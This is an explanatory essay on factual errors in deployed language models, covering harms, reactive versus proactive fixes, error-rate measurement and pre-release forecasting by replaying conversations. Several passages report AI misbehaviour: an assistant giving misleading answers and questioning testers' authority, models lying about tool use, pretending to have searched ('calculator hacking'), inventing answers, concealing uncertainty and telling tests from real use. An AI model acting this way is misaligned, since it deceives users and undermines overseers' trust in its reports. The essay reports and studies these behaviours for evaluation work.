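# Preventing and Correcting Factual Errors in Deployed Language Models

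## Factual harms and the case that companies can only react

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on enormous collections of text and then deploy them in chatbots, search engines and customer-service tools. People ask them about drug doses, court deadlines, refunds and candidates for office, and some of the answers are false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

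Likely text is often true, but a language model can rate a false statement as likely even if it was trained only on true ones. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of these systems' potential harms, gives a small example. A model that has seen only two true sentences, one saying that Leila owns a car and the other that Max owns a cat, may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely.

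People can lose money, health, reputation or a vote because of a language model's false answer. On the reactive view, the company could not have prevented the harm, because nobody can know which falsehood will do damage until it has done some. The company's job is therefore to respond quickly and well. Testing this view requires some care about what counts as a harm and what counts as a reaction.

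### When an error becomes a harm

A factual harm is loss or injury to a person that follows from a false statement by a deployed model. It takes a chain of three events. The model states a falsehood, someone believes it, and someone acts on it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against an eviction notice. The chatbot answers thirty days, the true limit is ten, and she files on day twenty and loses her home. Had she looked at the court's website first, the same false sentence would have cost her nothing. (The person who suffers need not be the person who asked, since a false statement about someone's past can reach an employer without that person ever seeing it.)

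*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* distinguishes error from harm, noting that false output can be harmless but can do material damage in fields such as medicine and law. A summary of more recent evidence by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, emphasizes that the damage comes when users leave false output unchecked or take it at face value.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from deciding whether to appeal an eviction, but convenience and trust plausibly make people less likely to correct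 errors there too.

Trust also grows with accuracy. The 2021 catalogue suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. Over 1,000 questions, the better model gives 10 false answers and the worse one gives 500. Even if nobody checks the better model's answers, it does more harm only if users of the worse one catch or ignore over 98% of its errors, or if people bring the better model much more serious questions. The second condition is more plausible. Either way, the number of harms can change independently of the number of errors. A company can reduce harm by making the model err less, making users less ready to believe an error, or adding a check before anyone acts on the answer.

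### Where each measure acts in a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing.

The first big expense is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The developer can reduce factual errors at this stage mainly by choosing which text to collect, what to filter out, and which duplicates to drop. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples, human ratings and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewards for answers that a program can check. The developer can also work on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and on abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that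 one does not know.

Next, someone builds a product around the model. A search tool or a set of documents lets the model ground its answers, which means basing them on material that the system retrieves or the user supplies when the question is asked. This stage also includes adding output filters. Before release, the developer tests the result on banks of factual questions and tries to forecast how often the model will fail in use.

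After release, the company can search production traffic, the real conversations people have with the model, for errors, and users can complain. The company can then train the model further, update its databases of facts, and repair particular errors. It can also run regression tests, which are stored cases of past failures, on each new version. More than one company may be involved. If a shop's customer-service bot runs on another firm's model, the shop controls the documents, but only the developer can retrain the model.

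A proactive measure is one a company builds to find or prevent a kind of error before anyone has reported it. A reactive measure is one it takes because someone has reported a particular error. Proactive measures can therefore come after a model's release, as when a team searches last week's conversations for false medical claims that no one has reported.

Some technical papers define these terms differently. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) call a method "proactive" if it changes the model and "reactive" if it intervenes while the model is generating an answer, in *LLM Ghostbusters*, a paper on models that invent names of software packages. Their definition makes document retrieval reactive. By the definition above it is proactive, because it works for the first person who asks a question, before anyone has complained. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026)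 similarly separate "prevention", which changes data or training, from "mitigation", which improves output that a model has already produced. Both schemes classify measures by where they act in the system, so neither shows whether a company has to wait until someone is harmed before it can act.

### The reactive view at its strongest

The view that companies can only react to factual harms rests on two claims. The first is that nobody can foresee the failures, because users can ask about anything and the world keeps changing. The second is that nobody can prevent them, because models inevitably err.

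The best scholarly case for the first claim comes from inside the industry, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They note that a model's average performance improves smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and size, but that particular abilities are harder to predict. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. People can also type anything, so a developer may release a system without knowing how it behaves on inputs that nobody tried.

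In one of their examples, they asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems but got the details wrong, including the year and nature of an error by IBM's Watson. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask. Someone testing the assistant's factual accuracy would be unlikely to think of asking it for something offensive.

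*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) argues that a system facing unbounded tasks in an unbounded future must go beyond its finite experience and will sometimes make mistakes. Xu classifies an answer that was once true as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. But if the tenant with the eviction notice relies on a deadline that changed last month, she has still relied on a false statement, and her loss is a factual harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, which it calls an "evaluation gap".

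Companies were saying something close to the first claim in early 2023, when public chatbots were new. In February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported on the first week of a search engine with a built-in chatbot and said that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published on 5 April, said "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and argued for learning from real-world use. The reactive view usually starts from this statement, which gives it less support than it needs. The limit OpenAI described concerned how people would use and abuse the technology, and the statement discussed false answers separately. An earlier OpenAI post about its first years of selling access to models also focused on misuse, which it said often came "in different forms than we feared most". The 2023 statement also described more than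 six months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release.

According to that statement, a main source of data for improving GPT-4's factual accuracy was ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong. OpenAI was reacting to reported errors, but the resulting training also affected answers to questions nobody had complained about. OpenAI's position has since shifted. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, which is undated but later, keeps the principle of learning from deployment and adds that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize".

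Google came closest to making both claims at once. It published its May 2024 post *AI Overviews* after a week of public mockery of the AI summaries above its search results. Google wrote that it had tested the summaries extensively, but that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. It added that some errors were bound to occur with billions of searches a day. Google also states on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

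The second claim has more formal support. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no model can be free of hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver, and this conclusion has spread far beyond computer science. Illinois Tech's library research guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, tells students that "we now know" hallucinations are inevitable, citing a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and a colleague. But OpenAI's announcement of that paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists inevitability as a misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine.

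The two sides agree that models cannot know everything, but they disagree about whether declining to answer is a workable way to avoid errors. Xu thinks it is not, because a machine that answered only what it had memorised would be a database. Xu also expects little from a second model that screens the first one's answers, since some of the cases it screens will be unlike anything in its own training.

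Together, these claims make a serious argument that companies can only react. If a company can neither list the failures in advance nor remove them through training, a complaint is the first reliable sign that a particular failure exists.

### What would count against it

Companies can't predict the exact question that a model will get wrong, and they don't need to. Predicting the kind of error is much easier, and the 2021 catalogue did so for medicine and law about a year before ChatGPT existed. Predicting how often errors will occur falls between the two in difficulty. Ganguli and colleagues themselves compare the problem to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. An estimate of a model's average error rate would be very useful to a company deciding whether to release it.

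Forecasts recorded before release that prove accurate would therefore count against the first claim, as would tests that find a kind of harmful error before the public does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes making such forecasts by replaying past conversations with a new model and counting its failures. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the failures were things like lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden content, so the result applies to false answers only by analogy. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day in a service that handled a billion messages daily. If the errors that hurt people are mostly rarer than that, or keep belonging to kinds that no test covers, the first claim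 still holds for those errors.

The second claim fails to distinguish "never zero" from "no lower than now", and only "never zero" has been proved. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that result but show that good enough training data and methods can make the chance of meeting one of the unavoidable errors arbitrarily small. Real data may never be that good. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the 2026 safety report, hallucinations "have become less common". This is evidence against "no lower than now", though it does not show which measures caused the decline. Better evidence would be a measure that a company applied before any complaint and that reduced harmful errors in live use, while the model still answered enough questions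 to be useful. A better test score alone would not be enough, because of the evaluation gap.

The reactive view also holds only if companies can neither foresee failures nor prevent them. Abstention and grounding do not require foreknowledge of any particular question, so they may prevent failures that nobody foresaw. If a company can foresee a failure but not prevent it, it can still warn users or keep the model out of that subject. The claim that failures are unforeseeable, if pushed far enough, also undermines the case for reacting to them. If every failure were unique, fixing one would protect nobody, because nobody would encounter it again. In its post, Google says it does not fix searches one by one and looks for changes that help "broad sets of queries", including ones it has not yet seen. That approach works only if failures fall into groups of similar cases, which testers can look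 for.

### Four yardsticks

The measures can be compared by whether they work, their coverage and their drawbacks. Coverage is the share of harmful errors that a measure can prevent, catch or correct. Reactive measures have inherently limited coverage because someone has to notice the error and report it, and the tenant may never learn that the chatbot misled her. The drawbacks include the money and staff time a measure requires, and the correct answers that users lose when a cautious model declines to give them.

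Speed is the time between an error's first appearance and the point where it stops harming people. For a reactive measure, that time starts when the first person is harmed, which may be well before anyone complains. A proactive measure can reduce it to zero, but sometimes delays the release. Durability is whether the protection lasts when users rephrase the question, the company ships a new version or the facts change. Spracklen and colleagues require a version of this durability from any repair. It should suppress an error across many wordings, because a fix for one exact prompt fails as soon as someone words it differently.

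## Measuring factual errors before release

Before releasing a model, a company can ask it thousands of questions and estimate whether it makes a serious mistake in one answer out of five or one out of a hundred. The estimate depends on many choices by the testers, so two equally accurate models can have very different measured error rates.

### From a prompt to a rate

Testers first choose prompts, the questions or requests they will give the model. They can take these from public question banks. SimpleQA contains fact-seeking questions with short answers, FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people, and LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. A company that already runs a chatbot can instead use prompts similar to those its users send.

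The model then writes its answers. Testers decide whether it may search the web, how long it may reason and how many tries it gets.

A grader, the person or model that judges the answers, can mark a short answer against a key. Long answers mix true and false statements, so the grader first splits them into claims. "You have thirty days to appeal, and the form is free" contains two claims, and one could be false while the other is true. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes this method for the LongFact and FActScore prompts. The grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI model. One run of o3 went through an answer and listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. OpenAI put the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another run of o3, along with the prompt and the full answer. That run searched the web and marked each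 claim true, false or unsure.

Web access lets the grader check facts it never learned in training, but a search can also mislead it. If the tenant's state allows ten days but most websites describe a state that allows thirty, a grader that doesn't check which state they describe may accept the false claim that the tenant has thirty days.

Testers must also decide how to score a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but perhaps thirty days". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because a hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should separate hallucination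 from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

### One set of answers, several rates

The last step is to choose what to divide the number of errors by. Suppose testers ask a model ten questions about housing law. It declines two and answers eight, making ten claims in each answer. Four of the 80 claims are false. Three of them, including the wrong deadline, are in one answer, and the fourth, a slightly wrong date for an old statute, is in another.

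The claim-level error rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Two of the ten responses contain a false claim, so the response-level error rate is 20%, or 10% if the testers count only major errors. The model attempted eight questions and made a false claim in two of its answers, so the error rate among attempted questions is 25%. A company could truthfully publish any of these numbers as its "hallucination rate".

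Each rate can also improve without helping users. If the model added ten true but trivial claims to every answer, the claim-level rate would halve to 2.5%, but the tenant would still miss her deadline. If the model declined more of the questions it would have answered correctly, the rate per attempted question would get worse while the other response-level rates stayed the same. The share of responses with a major error is probably the most informative measure of factual harm, since a person usually acts on an answer as a whole. Even this share is only a rough guide, because a grader can rate an error as major when it hurts nobody.

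The GPT-5 card contains an example of how much the error rate depends on whether unanswered questions are included in the denominator. On SimpleQA without web access, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini. But it answered only 22% of the questions correctly, which implies that it left about half of them unanswered. Of those it attempted, it got about 54% wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The error rate therefore fell by about two thirds when measured over all questions, but by less than a third when measured over attempted questions.

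### OpenAI's results for GPT-5

For the card's main factuality test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, as ChatGPT does by default, and so could the language model that graded them. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, with o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. The first three columns of figures below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is calculated from them, assuming every claim was either correct or incorrect.

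| Model | Claims that are false | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The number of correct claims shows whether a model became more accurate or merely said less. The improvement in gpt-5-thinking came mostly from greater accuracy, since it made about 70% fewer false claims per answer than o3 but only 6% fewer correct ones. gpt-5-main made 38% fewer false claims than GPT-4o but also 13% fewer correct ones, so some of its improvement came from shorter or less detailed answers.

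Other tests have the opposite problem and reward length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

The error rate of gpt-5-thinking is nearly the same by claim and by answer, even though each answer contains seven or eight claims. If false claims were spread at random, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one. The measured rate by answer is only 4.8% because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because false claims tend to cluster in the same answers. The result therefore depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between major and minor errors.

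The choice of prompts also affects the measured error rate. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the card, shows that gpt-5-thinking's claim-level error rate is between 0.7% and 1.0% on the LongFact and FActScore prompts, less than a quarter of its rate on prompts from everyday use. The grading procedures may account for some of the difference. Still, a biography of a notable person is easy to look up, and people ask chatbots about much messier subjects. A company that tested only on the public prompts could badly underestimate how often its users would encounter errors.

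### How far to trust the grader

To validate the grader for the everyday prompts, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people.

The 75% agreement rate probably does not describe ordinary claims, though disagreement on a quarter of claims looks alarming beside a measured error rate of 4.5%. The grader called at most 13% of any model's claims false. If people had disagreed with it on 25% of a typical sample, they must have rejected claims that it accepted in at least 12% of the sample. They would then have found about as many extra errors as the grader, or more, but OpenAI found the reverse. The sample probably had a higher share of doubtful claims than normal answers do, or some of the disagreement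 involved claims that one side marked "unsure". Either way, the grader may be more reliable on ordinary claims than the figure suggests.

Grader mistakes matter more as models get better. Suppose a grader misses 20% of false claims and marks 2% of true ones as false. If a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, the measured error rate will be 9.8%, which is close. If a model gets 1% wrong, the measured rate will be 2.8%, and most of the claims marked false will actually be true. A tenfold improvement would therefore look like a 3.5-fold one. OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% on the LongFact prompts, so its grader must have marked less than 2% of true claims there as false. That rate does not show how many false claims the grader missed.

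Unless the grader favours one model, a comparison between two models is more trustworthy than either model's error rate, because the grader makes the same sorts of mistake on both. On the public prompts, o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's, and found more than five times as many errors in its own. If o3 is biased towards its own writing, the true gap is even wider.

Grading against an answer key avoids the judging model's mistakes but introduces those of whoever wrote the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect model would lose marks on all 16. The questions required several steps of reasoning, and keys for simple facts are presumably more accurate.

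### Following the figures through later models

OpenAI released two successors to GPT-5 by the end of 2025, and secondary accounts of their error rates conflict. Lyubimova, writing on the website Aigazine, reports that the rate rose with GPT-5.1 and then fell with GPT-5.2. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures from the news site Mashable in which the rate fell with both releases.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), resolves much of the conflict. It lists the share of ChatGPT answers "without errors" for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with and without search. The table below converts those shares into error rates and lists them beside the figures from the other two accounts. All figures are for the "Thinking" versions.

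| Account and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyubimova: false claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Lyubimova: answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| *GPT‑5.2*: "hallucinations" | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| OpenAI: answers with errors, search on | not given | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| OpenAI: answers with errors, search off | not given | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The GPT-5.1 column is the key. Lyubimova's 8.8% matches OpenAI's figure with search on, and Mashable's 12.7% matches the one with search off. So both accounts are probably right about different settings, and GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 with search and better without it. The match also suggests that an answer "without errors" in OpenAI's announcement means one without *major* errors. (The GPT-5.2 figures differ slightly between accounts, perhaps because OpenAI ran the model at different reasoning settings.)

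OpenAI's figures confirm that errors fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the earlier rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is based on Lyubimova's figures. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, says only that the model performs "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors, while the company's announcement advertises 30% fewer answers with errors. If the earlier rise was real, part of that 30% reduction only reversed it. Lyubimova's figures show a fall of about a fifth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

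Lyubimova's figures can't be compared directly with those in the original GPT-5 card. The card reports that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers, while Lyubimova's figures for the same model are 1.1% and 7.3%. Since the first rate fell and the second rose, a change in the test is a more likely explanation than a change in the model. For instance, splitting answers into smaller claims would lower the first rate, and counting more errors as major would raise the second. A reader who compared the card's 4.8% for GPT-5 with Lyubimova's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 was less accurate.

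OpenAI also reported that, with browsing on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including legal and regulatory questions, finance and tax, and current events. If that rate is measured per claim, as it was in the GPT-5 card, up to one in ten answers containing ten claims could still include a false one.

The same card reports a regression. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the prompt also demanded a strict format, such as only a whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model prioritizing the formatting instruction over reporting that the chart was missing. Its estimate of deception in real traffic, which includes invented facts and citations, fell from 7.7% to 1.6%,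 so an average over everyday use would have hidden the problem. OpenAI found this kind of false answer through its own tests, which proponents of the reactive view consider unrealistic. But it published the finding on the day it released the model, without having fixed the problem first.

By September 2026, OpenAI had changed how it reported results again. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers only conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but it cannot be added to the series that began with 4.8%, and customers have no estimate of how often an everyday answer from Astra is wrong.

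Comparing companies' error rates is harder still. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, lists results on three outside tests. The model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of the OpenAI test, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant fields. On ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard Google test in 12 languages, it answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly. These tests use difficult questions, so a 70% score doesn't mean that 30% of Claude's everyday answers were false. There is no way to convert these scores into the share of ordinary conversations with a major error, or to convert OpenAI's figures into Anthropic's.

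### Right once and right every time

Many tests of AI models measure the best a model can do. Some give credit if any one of several tries succeeds, a score known as pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of tries. That makes sense for a mathematical proof, because a checker can throw away the failures. It is less suitable when a user, such as a tenant, asks a question once and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

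A stricter score, pass^*k*, gives credit only if all *k* tries succeed. If each try has an independent chance *p* of being right, pass@4 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and pass^4 is *p*⁴. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 99.99% on pass@4 and 66% on pass^4.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test around the strict measure in *Humanity’s First Exam*. They wrote 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

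The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations within a family, they averaged 85.8%. The gap between each model's lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Repetition alone explains much of the drop for the best models, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. This also matters in real use, because someone who asks a chatbot several questions a day will soon get a wrong answer even if the error rate is only 3%.

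A tester who asks a question once and gets the right answer has learned rather little, because the model may answer incorrectly in another wording or setting. Kim and colleagues call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers the same question correctly in some other wording or setting, and reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist in every version they tried. In their experiments, the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings, which is a rough guide to how many versions of an important question a tester should try.

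The exam does not measure how often people encounter falsehoods, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and such a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Counting mugs has little in common with stating an appeal deadline, so a model's consistency on one may not predict its consistency on the other.

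Developers' own factuality figures can reflect a model's best performance. OpenAI produced the GPT-5.2 results in its announcement with search turned on and reasoning set to the maximum. It notes that output from its research environment may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Users on faster settings may see a higher error rate than the published one.

### Companies grading themselves

In the GPT-5 test, OpenAI chose the prompts, set up the grader and decided which results to publish. The production prompts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. OpenAI may have had a good reason for later switching from everyday prompts to flagged conversations, but the switch shows how freely a company can change the measure between models.

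There is some evidence that OpenAI wanted more than flattering numbers. It reported the missing-chart result, and its GPT-5.2 announcement warned that the models it used to detect errors "may make errors themselves". But a company can grade its own models honestly and still get the results wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI had to revise Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

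Outside benchmarks are a better answer to the objection. Anyone can run the LongFact and FActScore prompts on a model, and OpenAI published the exact instructions it gave its grader, so a sceptic can rerun that part of the GPT-5 evaluation. Google made Humanity's First Exam and competes with the other companies it tested, but Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that none of Google's models came first. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 92.4%. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, though the choice of tasks could still suit some models better than others.

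The main weakness of outside benchmarks is that they don't measure errors on the questions users actually ask. Benchmark writers rarely have access to what people ask a commercial chatbot, so they write questions that are easy to grade. Published questions can also leak into training data, which is one reason to keep some private, and Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. For GPT-5, both private and public tests showed improvement: gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower claim-level error rate than o3 on everyday prompts in the private test and made less than a fifth as many errors on the public tests. That agreement is good evidence that the model improved, but it gives much weaker support to the 4.8% figure. Outsiders could check that figure only if OpenAI let an auditor grade a sample of the same conversations.

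## Forecasting how often a released model will fail

Even if an auditor confirmed the 4.8% figure for GPT-5, it would describe conversations sampled before the release, but customers need to know how often the model will fail afterwards. A test score can forecast this only if the test prompts resemble future use, the sample is large enough to include rare failures, and the model behaves the same way for testers as for users.

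Ordinary tests rarely meet these conditions. Their prompts often differ from everyday ones, which greatly affected GPT-5's measured error rate. The tests contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while a popular chatbot may answer a hundred million in a day. Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose testers give a model *n* typical user questions and none of its answers recommends a lethal drug dose. The testers may simply have been lucky. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of containing such a recommendation, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

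(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a service that answers a hundred million questions a day, the bounds look like this:

| Answers tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
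| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To be 95% confident of at most one lethal recommendation a day, the company would have to grade three days' worth of answers and find no lethal recommendations. By the same arithmetic, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

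The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the test questions differ from what users ask, the bound doesn't apply to real use.

The rule of three matters mainly for falsehoods that are both rare and dangerous. Ordinary mistakes are common enough to measure directly. If about 5% of answers contain a major error, a sample of 1,000 will include around 50 such answers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

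### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI announced in June 2026 as deployment simulation. The method addresses the mismatch between test prompts and real ones by replaying past conversations. The researchers start with recent conversations between users and a model that OpenAI has already released. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. If the tenant had asked what her eviction notice meant and then how long she had to appeal, the sample might contain both questions and the old model's reply to the first.

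The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and the team adds any important ones to its list. For each kind on the list, the team finalizes the grader's instructions, counts how often the behaviour occurs, and uses that count as the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

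Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, such as a shop's customer-service bot.

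They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech and help with violent crime, and nine are mostly misaligned actions, such as lying about the use of tools. They did not track ordinary factual errors, in which a model states a falsehood without any sign that it has the correct information.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The baseline, OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts from past conversations where its models had failed, was correct 54% of the time.

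Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of 13 comparisons, all about disallowed content. Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremist content, where none of the models failed the hard prompts, so the test predicted no change. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

A tougher baseline assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split somewhat favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on every behaviour in the first group, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours those will be.

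The simulation is still useful because a company most needs a forecast when a new model differs from the old one. The table gives rates for five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Measured in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured in GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
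| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled. The team forecast this increase almost exactly without seeing the live results, while assuming no change would have missed it.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its flaws no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main flaw was that the environment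 generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem the team has since fixed. The factor of 2.5 still has to be confirmed by making new forecasts with the repaired system.

The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the April forecasts. A company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts, which were also no more accurate than assuming no change.

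The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is more directly relevant to the reactive view, whose proponents doubt that anyone can anticipate a failure nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in these releases. The team simulated that release in retrospect and found that the audit would have detected the behaviour in time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew it was there.

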